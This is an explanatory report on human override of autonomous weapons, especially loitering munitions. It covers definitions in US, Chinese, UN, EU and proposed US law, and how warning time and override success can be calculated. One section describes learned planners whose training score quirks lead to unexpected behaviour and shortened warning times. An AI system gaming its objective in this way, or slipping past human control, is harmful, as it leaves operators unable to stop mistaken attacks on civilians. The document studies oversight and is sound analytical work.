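# Human override of learned autonomous systems: how it is defined and how it can be verified

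## Engagement, override and learned planners explained

Human override is a person's command that stops or changes what an automated system would otherwise do, given in time to take effect. Pilots override autopilots, and drivers override parking assistants. For weapons, override also has a legal role. Since at least 2012, governments and campaign groups have tried to define weapons that find and attack targets on their own, and many of their definitions depend on what a person must or can do after switching the weapon on. In *Meaningful Human Command*, a study of how soldiers work with robots, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) say the American definition is the most commonly cited. Under that definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

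To engage a target is to use force against it, whether a person or the weapon selected it. Activation is the human act that starts the system, which may then act without further human input. Any override has to happen after activation and before engagement.

### One attack, from activation to impact

A loitering munition is a small single-use aircraft that carries a warhead. It circles over an area until its sensors detect a target, then crashes into it. Bode and Watts write in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023) that operators can launch one without knowing exactly where or when it will strike, which is much of its military appeal and also the source of the difficulty.

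A hypothetical munition has a camera and a radio link to an operator at a screen. To activate it, the operator marks a search area on a map, enters the types of vehicle to look for, and launches it. The munition flies to the area and circles. After a while its software picks out a truck as a target, and a box appears around the truck on the operator's screen. The munition turns towards the truck, lines up, dives and explodes on impact.

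Suppose the truck is an ambulance. To save it, a stop command has to take effect while the munition still has enough height and room to turn away. The last moment when this is possible is the commit point, which comes before impact. The warning time runs from when the system first shows what it is about to do, in this case when the box appears, until the commit point. The time spent circling beforehand does not count, because an operator could watch the screen attentively for an hour without getting any warning about this particular vehicle.

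Physics partly determines whether a machine can be stopped in time. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, uses trains as an example. A train's braking determines how long it needs to stop, and no rule can shorten that time. Regulators can only change the conditions, with speed limits or wider spacing, so that trains can stop in time. A defence ministry could likewise require a slower dive or an earlier box on the screen.

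For an override to work, several steps must succeed within the warning time. The display must show the target, and the operator must notice it, understand that it is an ambulance, decide to stop the attack and press the control. The link must then carry the command, and the munition must turn away. The override fails if any step fails or the steps together take too long, even when the control itself works.

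Perez describes a civilian case from February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. The riders failed to act, and nothing in Perez's account suggests that the button was faulty.

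Real munitions differ in how many chances they give an operator to exercise control. Bode and Watts count four for the Israeli Harop, based on its maker's description: the operator sets the area, can redirect the aircraft in flight, inspects the target on video before authorising the attack, and can call the attack off afterwards. The older Harpy, from the same company, searches for enemy radars and can home in on one without direct supervision after launch. Bode and Watts caution that outsiders cannot verify when armies use these weapons in autonomous modes and when in manual ones. The same caution applies to most public information on such weapons.

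### Approval and supervision

The operator may not respond when the box appears around the ambulance, perhaps because another screen has taken their attention or enemy jamming has cut the link. What the system does then depends on a design choice made long before.

A munition that requires approval attacks only on a human command, so if the operator does nothing, the ambulance drives on. An operator-supervised munition attacks unless a person stops it, so the same inaction leads to the ambulance being destroyed. The two versions may have identical screens and buttons and equally well-trained operators, but a distracted operator or a dead link results in a missed attack under approval and an attack nobody wanted under supervision. The length of the warning time therefore matters far more for a supervised weapon. It still matters under approval, because an operator who has approved an attack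 on the ambulance by mistake will want to take the approval back.

Public debate mostly uses the vocabulary of the "loop" instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, uses it to distinguish three types of weapon. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected; American policy calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but operators can monitor it and halt the attack. With a human "out of the loop", it selects and engages targets without further human involvement. Roughly, "in the loop" corresponds to approval and "on the loop" to supervision. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch similarly defined in-the-loop weapons as those that "select targets and deliver force only with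 a human command" (quoted in DiNapoli, *The End of the Loop*, 2026).

The match is loose, though. The Congressional Research Service places "fire and forget" missiles among the in-the-loop weapons because a person picks the target, even though it may be impossible to call such a missile back after launch. "In the loop" therefore means that a person chose the target, whether or not anyone can still stop the attack. DiNapoli considers the loop image outdated now that systems have become more complex. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. The directive in question, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because they too can attack without further input.

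The label can also vary for the same machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an American drone whose maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. STM, the manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2, insists that an operator fully performs the drone's missions, yet ICRC (2023), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that STM had earlier advertised an autonomous mode as well. An inspector could not settle either case by looking at the munition, because the answer depends on the software settings and the orders given to the crew.

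### Refusing, aborting, pausing and shutting down

People use "override" for at least four commands, and a weapon can offer one without the others.

An operator refuses a proposed target before the attack begins. Under approval, the operator can refuse by doing nothing, but under supervision they must act in time. The munition then keeps searching, and unless its software records refusals, it may propose the same target, such as an ambulance, again a minute later.

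Aborting, which soldiers also call a wave-off, ends an attack already under way. It has the tightest deadline of any command because the munition is already diving and the commit point is close. It also demands the most from the aircraft, which must be able to pull out of the dive. The Harop's maker says an operator can abort and then attack again with the same munition.

Pausing temporarily suspends some of the system's functions. The munition might keep flying and filming but choose no targets until the pause ends.

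Shutting down stops all of a system's functions, and for an aircraft in flight there may be no harmless way to do it. A munition that loses its motor, for example, still falls with its warhead. Perez describes the same difficulty in chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the process down in a set order.

Hepworth and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their review of writing on "meaningful human control". The writers they review ask that an operator be able to change the system's settings, deactivate it, or prevent it from engaging a particular target, in each case with enough time to understand the situation and decide. Evidence about one command does not apply to another. For example, a trial in which crews reliably shut down circling munitions would show very little about whether they could abort a dive.

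A separate literature in civilian engineering covers the difference between pausing a system and shutting it down. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop. An emergency stop halts the system completely, and someone then has to restart it, which can be slow and expensive. An intervention changes the system's behaviour for a limited time or a single case, while the system stays active in the background, ready to resume.

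Herrmann's main example is the automatic brake in lorries. The brake may trigger needlessly when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch it off and sometimes forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the brake for a preset time and signalled when it was active again would avoid this problem. Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they require. Stopping and resuming the system requires the least, as when a driver halts an automatic parking manoeuvre to let children pass. Taking over the controls requires more, and changing the system's data or thresholds still more. Herrmann derives the ranking from theory and reports no experiments on it.

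Herrmann observes that people avoid using an emergency stop because of the losses it causes, and let the process run instead. This applies directly to weapons. An operator whose only override throws away the munition, and perhaps the mission, has a reason to hesitate, and hesitating uses up warning time. An override that loses less should make operators more willing to intervene.

An override that works when the operator gives it can still fail later if it lapses. Automatic resumption is convenient in a lorry brake, but if a pause in a supervised weapon expires by itself, the operator's silence again counts as consent. Burak Oktenli examines a closely related problem in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. A loitering munition loses its radio link, and its software rightly withdraws permission to engage while leaving permission to fly and observe. The link then returns for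 a moment. If full permission returns at once, an enemy who jams in short pulses can influence when the weapon is free to attack. Oktenli proposes withdrawing permission immediately and restoring it slowly, based on evidence that persists or fresh input from the operator.

### What a learned planner is

A planner is the part of the software that chooses what to do next, such as keep circling, move closer, turn or dive. Engineers can write one by hand, and the Harpy follows something close to a written rule. It compares radar signals with frequency bands that its crew loaded before launch, homes in on a match, and can return to circling if the signal disappears. Someone with the design documents could work out in advance what it should do when a radar switches off halfway through an attack.

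A learned planner is built differently. Engineers decide what information the software receives, such as camera images, height and speed, and which actions it can take. They set a goal, often as a numerical score, with points for hitting a vehicle of the right type and deductions for wasting fuel or hitting something else. They also supply either recordings of well-flown attacks or a simulator in which the software can make thousands of attempts. A training program then adjusts the planner's internal numbers, which may run into the millions, in small steps to improve the score. After training, those numbers determine how the planner acts. No engineer has written down what it should do about an ambulance half hidden by trees, and inspecting the numbers will rarely show what it would do.

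If nobody changes the planner's numbers, the same input will normally produce the same action. But a camera can deliver far more different scenes than anyone could test, and the score includes only what the engineers thought to put into it. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays near the platoon sergeant because a quirk in the scoring has led it to favour familiar data when choosing which beacon to follow. Soldiers might mistake this for affection. The quirk in this invented example is harmless, but a similar one in an attack planner would not be. Bode and Watts, drawing on the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, note that learning-based systems may reach their goals in ways that people would not find logical or reasonable.

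Learned planners affect override through timing. In a hand-written design, an engineer might specify that the box appears, that the munition then holds its height for a fixed interval, and that it dives at a fixed angle. The engineer can then calculate the warning time and commit point. With a learned planner, the interval, height and angle can all come out of training and can vary from one scene to the next. If the score rewards quick hits, training will tend to favour short approaches, which leave short warnings even though no one specified them. A steeper or faster dive also shifts the commit point. No design document contains these values. Engineers can impose a fixed delay from outside the planner, but they have to measure whatever they leave to the planner, and measure it again when the planner changes. The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy requires a weapon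 to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

The number of weapons in service that work this way is uncertain. In their 2023 catalogue of 24 loitering munitions, Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. Just Security describes a later Russian munition, the V2U, deployed in February 2025, which can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. But recognising a target and planning an attack are separate tasks, and a munition may use learned software for the first and written rules for the second.

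### Testing, verification and validation

Engineers use testing, verification and validation to find out whether a system does what it should. Testing means running the system under chosen conditions and recording what happens. Verification means checking that the system meets its written specification. Validation means checking that the system serves its purpose in the conditions where people will use it. The U.S. Department of Defense requires all three for autonomous weapons, though its directive's glossary defines none of them. Verification is the hardest of the three for a learned planner, because most situations have no written specification to check its behaviour against.

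Suppose a manufacturer says that "a person can stop this before it engages" about the circling munition. This doesn't specify which of the four commands the claim refers to, how much warning the person gets, or whether the claim still holds when the link is poor and the operator is watching several other munitions. What evidence would justify the claim?

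## How policies, bills and treaties define autonomy by human intervention

A working stop button affects a weapon's legal classification in some texts but not in others. American policy classes a munition as autonomous if it can find and attack a target by itself, even if an operator can stop it. A criterion that China has put forward at the United Nations would exclude a munition with such a button from the regulated category.

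Two tests explain the difference. The independence test is whether a weapon can select and engage a target with no further human input after activation. The no-stop test is whether people are unable to end its mission once it is running. For example, an operator-supervised munition might be about to dive on an ambulance, while its operator has a working control to stop it and ample time to use it. The munition is autonomous under the independence test because it will attack if the operator does nothing, but it is not autonomous under the no-stop test because the operator can stop it.

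An inspector could settle either test with a single trial. One attack while nobody touches the controls would show that the munition can act independently, and one attack called off by the operator, on a clear day with a good radio link, would show that it can be stopped. Neither trial would measure how often an operator would stop a mistaken attack in time, and the safety of the people in the ambulance depends on that.

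### The American directive

The best-known version of the independence test is in Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023 with *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). In both versions, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets without an operator intervening. Both expressly include weapons with an override, as long as the weapon can continue without further input. The 2012 text uses "human operator" and the 2023 text uses only "operator", but the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so a second computer supervising the first would not count as one.

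A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer itself on the final approach, provided the operator decides what to attack. Fire-and-forget homing missiles also qualify if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The definition does not require that anyone be able to call the missile back, so a semi-autonomous weapon can be impossible to stop after launch and therefore harder to override than an autonomous weapon with a good override.

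The 2023 text defines a "specific target group", which the 2012 text left undefined. The term means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class or type of target, such as one model of tank. An operator who sends a munition to attack any tank of that model has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, and the munition is autonomous. The directive states this limit outright, although Just Security infers it from the repeated word "particular".

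Operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, be designed to let operators intervene and end engagements before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". This deadline is looser than the commit point. For example, an operator who halts a group of munitions after one has hit an ambulance, but before the others hit four more, may have met the deadline, depending on who decides what damage is acceptable. Because the definition concerns what the designers meant to provide, a weapon could satisfy it even if operators seldom managed to intervene in time.

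A weapon's category determines who must approve it. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the requirement for an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review if the department does not intend them to act autonomously in any mode.

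Some defensive weapons are also exempt. The 2012 text exempted supervised weapons that protect crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise, as long as they did not select people as targets. The 2023 text still limits the exemption to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, but extends it to weapons located some distance from the base they protect and to those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An incoming missile may leave no time to ask for approval, which helps explain the exemption. But it applies to the weapons with the shortest warning times, whose role is similar to that of the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

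Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications could not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 text does not contain this rule but has a broader one, under which a weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else end them or obtain further input. A munition that has lost its link cannot obtain input, but the broader rule does not clearly require it to stop while it is still within that time and area.

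The deletion may matter less than it appears, because the old rule never applied to weapons approved as autonomous. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when its communications link fails has an autonomous mode, so it still goes to the senior review. But the Pentagon did lose a plain design requirement that engineers could test by switching off a radio.

### China's criterion

China's position papers contain the clearest test based on whether people can stop a weapon. China submitted them to talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The 2018 paper listed five basic characteristics of the weapons China wanted the talks to cover: they are lethal, they act without human intervention or control throughout their task, nobody can stop them once they have started, their effects are indiscriminate,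 and they evolve, learning from their surroundings until their abilities exceed what people expected. A second paper, in 2022, used this list to describe "unacceptable" weapons. Under that paper, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time.

Drawing the line there is defensible, because a weapon that nobody can recall is close to what many people fear when they hear "killer robot". The no-stop test also excludes the supervised defences that navies have used on ships for decades. The independence test includes them, so the American directive has to exempt many of them from its review.

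Because the 2018 criterion covers only weapons that are "impossible" to stop, a manufacturer can escape the category by demonstrating any way of stopping the weapon. A supervised munition that gives its operator a fifth of a second's warning falls outside the category because it has a stop button, even if nobody could press it in time. A government could build weapons that attack by themselves, add a nominal abort command to each, and describe them all as outside the prohibition.

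The other characteristics narrow the category further, because China presents them all as features of a single kind of weapon. A learned planner whose parameters stay fixed after training does not evolve in China's sense, even if it behaves in surprising ways. It is hard to think of a weapon in service that has all five features, and governments have little reason to build one.

### The UN talks and the EU's stop button

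A Group of Governmental Experts has met under the same convention since 2017. Its draft, the rolling text, uses the independence test. The November 2024 version described weapons that can identify and/or select, and engage, a target without intervention by a human user in carrying out those tasks. The supervised munition would fall within this description, because a stop button that nobody presses is not an intervention. The draft also called for human judgement and control suited to the context.

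The draft still has no legal force. On 21 November 2026 the convention's Seventh Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus among its 128 member states, and those opposed included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing humanitarian law already governs the technology. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

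Delegates instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. The convention is therefore unlikely to produce a binding definition before the end of 2028, and until then each government can use its own.

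The most literal stop-button rule is in a civilian law, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which will apply to high-risk systems such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Designers will have to give the people overseeing such a system a "stop" button, or a similar procedure, that halts it in a safe state. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

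Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an override, so a company cannot take a system out of that category by adding one. This avoids the main weakness of China's criterion. But the Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a loitering munition will not need the stop procedure that high-risk hospital software will. Lawmakers also could not copy the article unchanged into a weapons treaty, because it sets no time limit and a munition halfway through a dive may have no safe state to halt in.

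### NSPM-11 and "controllability"

In 2026 both the White House and members of the Senate tried to change the American rules. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the comparisons below use the 2023 wording.

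The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition sets no deadline. Outcomes include harm that has already happened, so corrective action could mean retraining a munition's software a week after it destroyed an ambulance. The directive's definition of a supervised weapon is stricter, because the operator must be able to act before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the Pentagon replaced that definition with the memorandum's, its policy on autonomous weapons would lose its only deadline for an override.

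The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. An off switch held by a software supplier would be a defect under this requirement, which does not affect the operator's own stop control.

Reactions to the memorandum differed. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies on military AI, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, did not see a dramatic break either. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. These views are compatible, because the memorandum left the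 detailed safeguards to a directive that the Pentagon had not yet written.

The same terms were central to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, and that the Pentagon rejected these limits on 27 February. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits them subject to review and has no separate category for "fully" autonomous ones. A supervised munition could therefore be a lawful use for the Pentagon, but whether Anthropic's limit ruled it out depended on what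 "fully" meant.

### What the "or" adds in the HALO Act

Three days after the memorandum, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would put much of the directive into law. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, borrows many of the directive's definitions but changes the central one, defining an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without a human operator intervening or communicating with it.

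The directive considers a weapon autonomous only if it both selects and engages targets on its own, whereas the bill requires just one of three functions, which include identifying and engaging targets. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by the missile's crew is therefore semi-autonomous under the directive but autonomous under the bill, because it engages the target on its own. The bill also classifies an armed drone as autonomous if its software marks trucks on a screen, even if the drone fires only on command, because it identifies targets on its own. Read literally, the bill's definition covers most modern guided weapons.

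The bill also keeps a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which may do some things by themselves, including "identifying potential targets". The drone that marks trucks is then both autonomous and semi-autonomous. This overlap matters a great deal for the senior review, but hardly at all for the bill's design and safety rules, which apply to both kinds of weapon (though only to those that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets, or for similar tasks). The bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review only if they lack the "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". If identifying targets is enough to make a weapon autonomous, the drone has that capability and loses the exemption, as does nearly every other weapon the exemption was meant for.

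Schiff's office may have intended this. The attack on the ambulance goes wrong at identification, and an operator who approves the strike may be relying on the software's label. But the next subparagraph, on weapons with human supervision, returns to "select and engage", so the "or" may be a drafting error. The committee considering the bill could resolve the ambiguity by changing one word.

Elsewhere the bill is clearer than the directive. It restores the 2012 rule on lost communications and extends it to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. It also withdraws the exemption for local defence where the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Weapons would have to record target data and operators' actions in enough detail for a review after each engagement. Without these records, nobody could determine whether an operator had a real chance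 to intervene.

The new communications rule is ambiguous. It forbids attacks on individual targets, groups or "general classes" that an operator has not previously selected. This could mean that an operator must select each target in advance, or that selecting a whole class is enough. Under the second reading, a munition sent after one model of tank could still find and attack tanks of that model after losing its communications link.

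### Hard cases

Applied to real weapons, the independence test and the no-stop test often disagree. The table relies on public descriptions, which may be incomplete.

| Weapon | Category under the 2023 directive | Can a person stop it after activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy, loaded with radar frequencies | Autonomous | Only if its crew keep a link that can recall it |
| Altius, with an operator supervising | Autonomous | Yes |
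| Altius, with an operator approving each attack | Semi-autonomous in that mode | Yes |
| Operation Spiderweb drones after losing their link | Semi-autonomous, if operators had selected specific targets | No |
| V2U, as Ukrainian intelligence describes it | Autonomous | Not without a radio link |

The Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, shows that a weapon can be autonomous in the directive's sense without any learned software. Its crew choose a type of target by choosing a band of radar frequencies. If they knew that exactly one radar in the search area used that band, and launched it on that basis, the Harpy might count as a semi-autonomous homing munition, so its classification may depend on what the crew know about the area.

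The Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although its operators make the final decision. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if no mode is "intended" to be autonomous, so a capability that operators are forbidden to use may not count. Under the HALO Act, the capability alone would count. The bill's definition is easier to check because engineers can examine software but not intentions. It is also harsher on an army that has deliberately chosen not to use a weapon's autonomous capability.

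A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating forces in Libya, without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its maker, which insists on full human control, disputes this. The drone's capabilities do not show which mode its users chose in Libya.

In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security writes that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and that the drones could then adjust their paths, identify and prioritise targets and strike even if the radio link failed. The drones are semi-autonomous because a person chose the targets, but unlike with the supervised munition, nobody could have stopped a strike after losing the link, even if a mechanic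 was standing beside the aircraft. Even the 2012 rule on lost communications would have allowed this, because it protected a person's choice of target but not their ability to change it.

Accounts differ on the Russian V2U, a drone that can reportedly attack with no operator involved. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, maintains that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", although Russia has come closest with the V2U. Yet CSIS also writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The disagreement is partly about definitions. CSIS describes a machine that, given a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals, finds the target and decides how to strike. The US directive requires only that a weapon select and engage targets, so the V2U could be an autonomous weapon under the directive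 and still fall short of CSIS's description.

Just Security also describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. If the approved group means those exact vehicles, the drones would have to tell them apart from others of the same model, which a camera may be unable to do. If it means any tank near the old position, the group becomes a class of targets, and the swarm becomes autonomous in mid-flight even though its software has not changed.

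The HALO Act would require a commander to review the attack before the swarm materially expanded its set of targets or its area. This is only a partial answer, because someone must first decide whether pursuing a scattered formation counts as an expansion. A working communications link to the swarm would help more than either definition, because the brigade could look at the new scene and decide again.

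CSIS's own proposal concerns software that commands other weapons. Such software can merge reports from many sensors and decide which drone strikes which target, while the drone only carries out the order. CSIS argues that the directive's test is about function, so the definition of an autonomous weapon should include any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that directs one. The armies fighting in Ukraine already coordinate their drones with similar software, though people still make the decisions. CSIS says a single strike by a small piloted drone takes a crew of three to six people, and it sees software as the only way to reduce that number.

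The proposal closes a gap. If software picks forty targets and sends a drone to each, reviewers who look only at a drone would find a simple machine that attacks the coordinates it receives and has a working abort button. They would miss that one supervisor has to judge forty attacks at once. But CSIS would extend the directive to any military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction, which could include planning tools far removed from any weapon. The limit would have to come from the words "select and engage", which would exclude, at least formally, software that only recommends targets to a person who decides.

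### Whether "appropriate" human judgment can be tested

A weapon's category decides who reviews it. As the standard for that review, both versions of the directive require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US Mission to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

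There is a good case for treating an override as one of several ways to exercise human judgment, and for allowing some weapons to do without it. The crew of a ship under missile attack have only seconds to respond, and requiring them to approve each interception could kill them. An operator searching for trucks may have many minutes. A fixed limit, such as the five-second minimum in one proposal, could be unworkable for the ship and far too short for the search. People can also exercise judgment before launch. A commander who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea reduces the danger to civilians, perhaps by more than a stop button would.

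Critics reply that the directive states no pass mark, so nobody can fail its test. Before a weapon is fielded, the senior officials must verify that its design, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. If an operator stopped seven out of ten mistaken attacks in trials, one official could approve the weapon and another reject it, and both would be following the directive. The directive does order "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, and for the Pentagon's ethical principles on AI. One of those principles calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior", but again sets no limit on how long that may take.

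Vague standards can become precise through use, as "reasonable care" has gained a fairly definite meaning over many published court cases. The Pentagon's reviews do not build up a similar public record. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Outsiders cannot find out what it has accepted as appropriate, and a manufacturer designing a new weapon may not know either.

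The HALO Act would instead require a designated commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", which sounds stricter but is no easier to measure. The bill also says that testing "may", but need not, examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the system's recommendations. This provision is less prominent but more useful, because testers can measure how much time operators have.

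The standard could vary between weapons and still be exact for each one. Before any trial of the circling munition, reviewers could write down which command they mean (such as refusing a target or aborting a dive), under what conditions it has to work, and what share of mistaken attacks the operator must stop. The Pentagon could do this under the current directive, but it would first have to know how many seconds an operator needs to give the command and how many are available before the weapon strikes.

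## Calculating whether a person has time to override

To find out whether an operator can stop the munition in time, start with a subtraction. Slack is the warning time minus the time that every step of the override chain takes:

slack = warning time − (display + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + transmission + effect)

Display is any lag before the operator has a clear picture of the vehicle in the box. Effect is the time the munition takes to begin obeying a command, excluding the turn itself, which the commit point already allows for. If slack is positive, the command arrives in time, but if it is negative, the munition destroys the ambulance even though the operator makes no mistakes.

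Slack changes from one attack to the next, because people do not respond at a constant speed and the munition may not always give the same warning. An inspector therefore needs a probability as well. The override success probability is the chance, under stated conditions, that the operator gives a needed override and that it takes effect before the commit point. It breaks down into three factors:

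override success probability = chance of recognising the error × chance that the link works × chance that slack is positive

The definition counts only attacks that the operator should stop. An operator who stopped every attack would score very well but make the weapon useless, so a test report should also state how often operators stop correct attacks. The formula also assumes a supervised weapon, which attacks unless the operator stops it. If the weapon needs approval before it attacks, the main concern is how often operators approve a mistaken attack.

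### A worked example

In an example with invented values, the supervised munition gives 6.0 seconds of warning. Display, transmission and effect together take 1.0 second, which leaves the operator 5.0 seconds to notice the box, understand that it surrounds an ambulance, decide, and press the control. The operator's median time for these steps is 4.4 seconds, so the median slack is 6.0 − 1.0 − 4.4 = 0.6 seconds. A manufacturer could truthfully say that the typical operator has enough time to override.

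Suppose that human response time follows a lognormal distribution, in which most responses fall near the median and a few take far longer. With a median of 4.4 seconds and a spread of 0.4, about two-thirds of responses take between 2.9 and 6.6 seconds. The chance of finishing within 5.0 seconds is the share of a standard bell curve below ln(5.0 ÷ 4.4) ÷ 0.4, or 0.32. That share is 62.5%, so more than a third of responses come too late.

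Timing is only one of the factors that determine whether an override succeeds. If the probability of having enough time is 0.625, the link works 90% of the time and the operator recognises 70% of errors, the probability of a successful override is 0.625 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 39%. Roughly six in ten mistaken attacks would go ahead, even if the override button always worked.

The next table changes the warning time and keeps everything else the same.

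| Warning time | Time left for the operator | Chance of acting in time | Override success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 2.0 s | 2% | 2% |
| 5.0 s | 4.0 s | 41% | 26% |
| 6.0 s | 5.0 s | 63% | 39% |
| 10.0 s | 9.0 s | 96% | 61% |

Halving the warning from 6 seconds to 3 reduces the chance of acting in time by far more than half, because operators usually need 4.4 seconds and only an exceptionally quick one can act in 2.0. The 3-second and 10-second versions have the same working stop control and would get the same result under China's no-stop criterion.

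Longer warnings help only up to a point, because the result cannot exceed 0.90 × 0.70, or 63%, however much time the operator has. The timing figure for 6 seconds is also 63%, but this is a coincidence. Beyond about ten seconds, the manufacturer would gain more from improving the radio or making the picture clearer than from lengthening the warning.

Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent, but in practice they may not be. An operator who hurries to beat the deadline may mistake the ambulance for an army truck. If testers measured a recognition rate of 70% with no time limit, that rate would then be too high for an operator with five seconds. It is safest to measure each factor under the conditions of a real attack, including the time pressure.

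### What nuclear engineers already calculate

Most of this arithmetic has a counterpart in studies of nuclear control rooms. In an analysis of a pressurised-water reactor published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, engineers calculated the latest moment at which an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria, then subtracted the time the action takes. They treated the remainder as additional time for action, which means the same thing as slack.

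A 2022 guide from the NRC to a method called IDHEAS-ECA goes on to the probability. It defines Pt as the chance that the time an action requires exceeds the time available, and Pc as the chance that the crew make an error of perception, judgment or execution even though they have enough time. The chance of failure is then:

1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

The chance of success is therefore (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), and these two factors closely match the recognition and timing factors for the munition. The munition calculation also includes the radio link. Unlike the munition, a reactor has no learned planner whose choices determine how much time the crew has.

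In the guide, the time required runs until the plant reaches the desired condition, which can be long after someone opens a valve. Likewise, testers of the munition should keep timing after the operator presses the button, until the aircraft responds.

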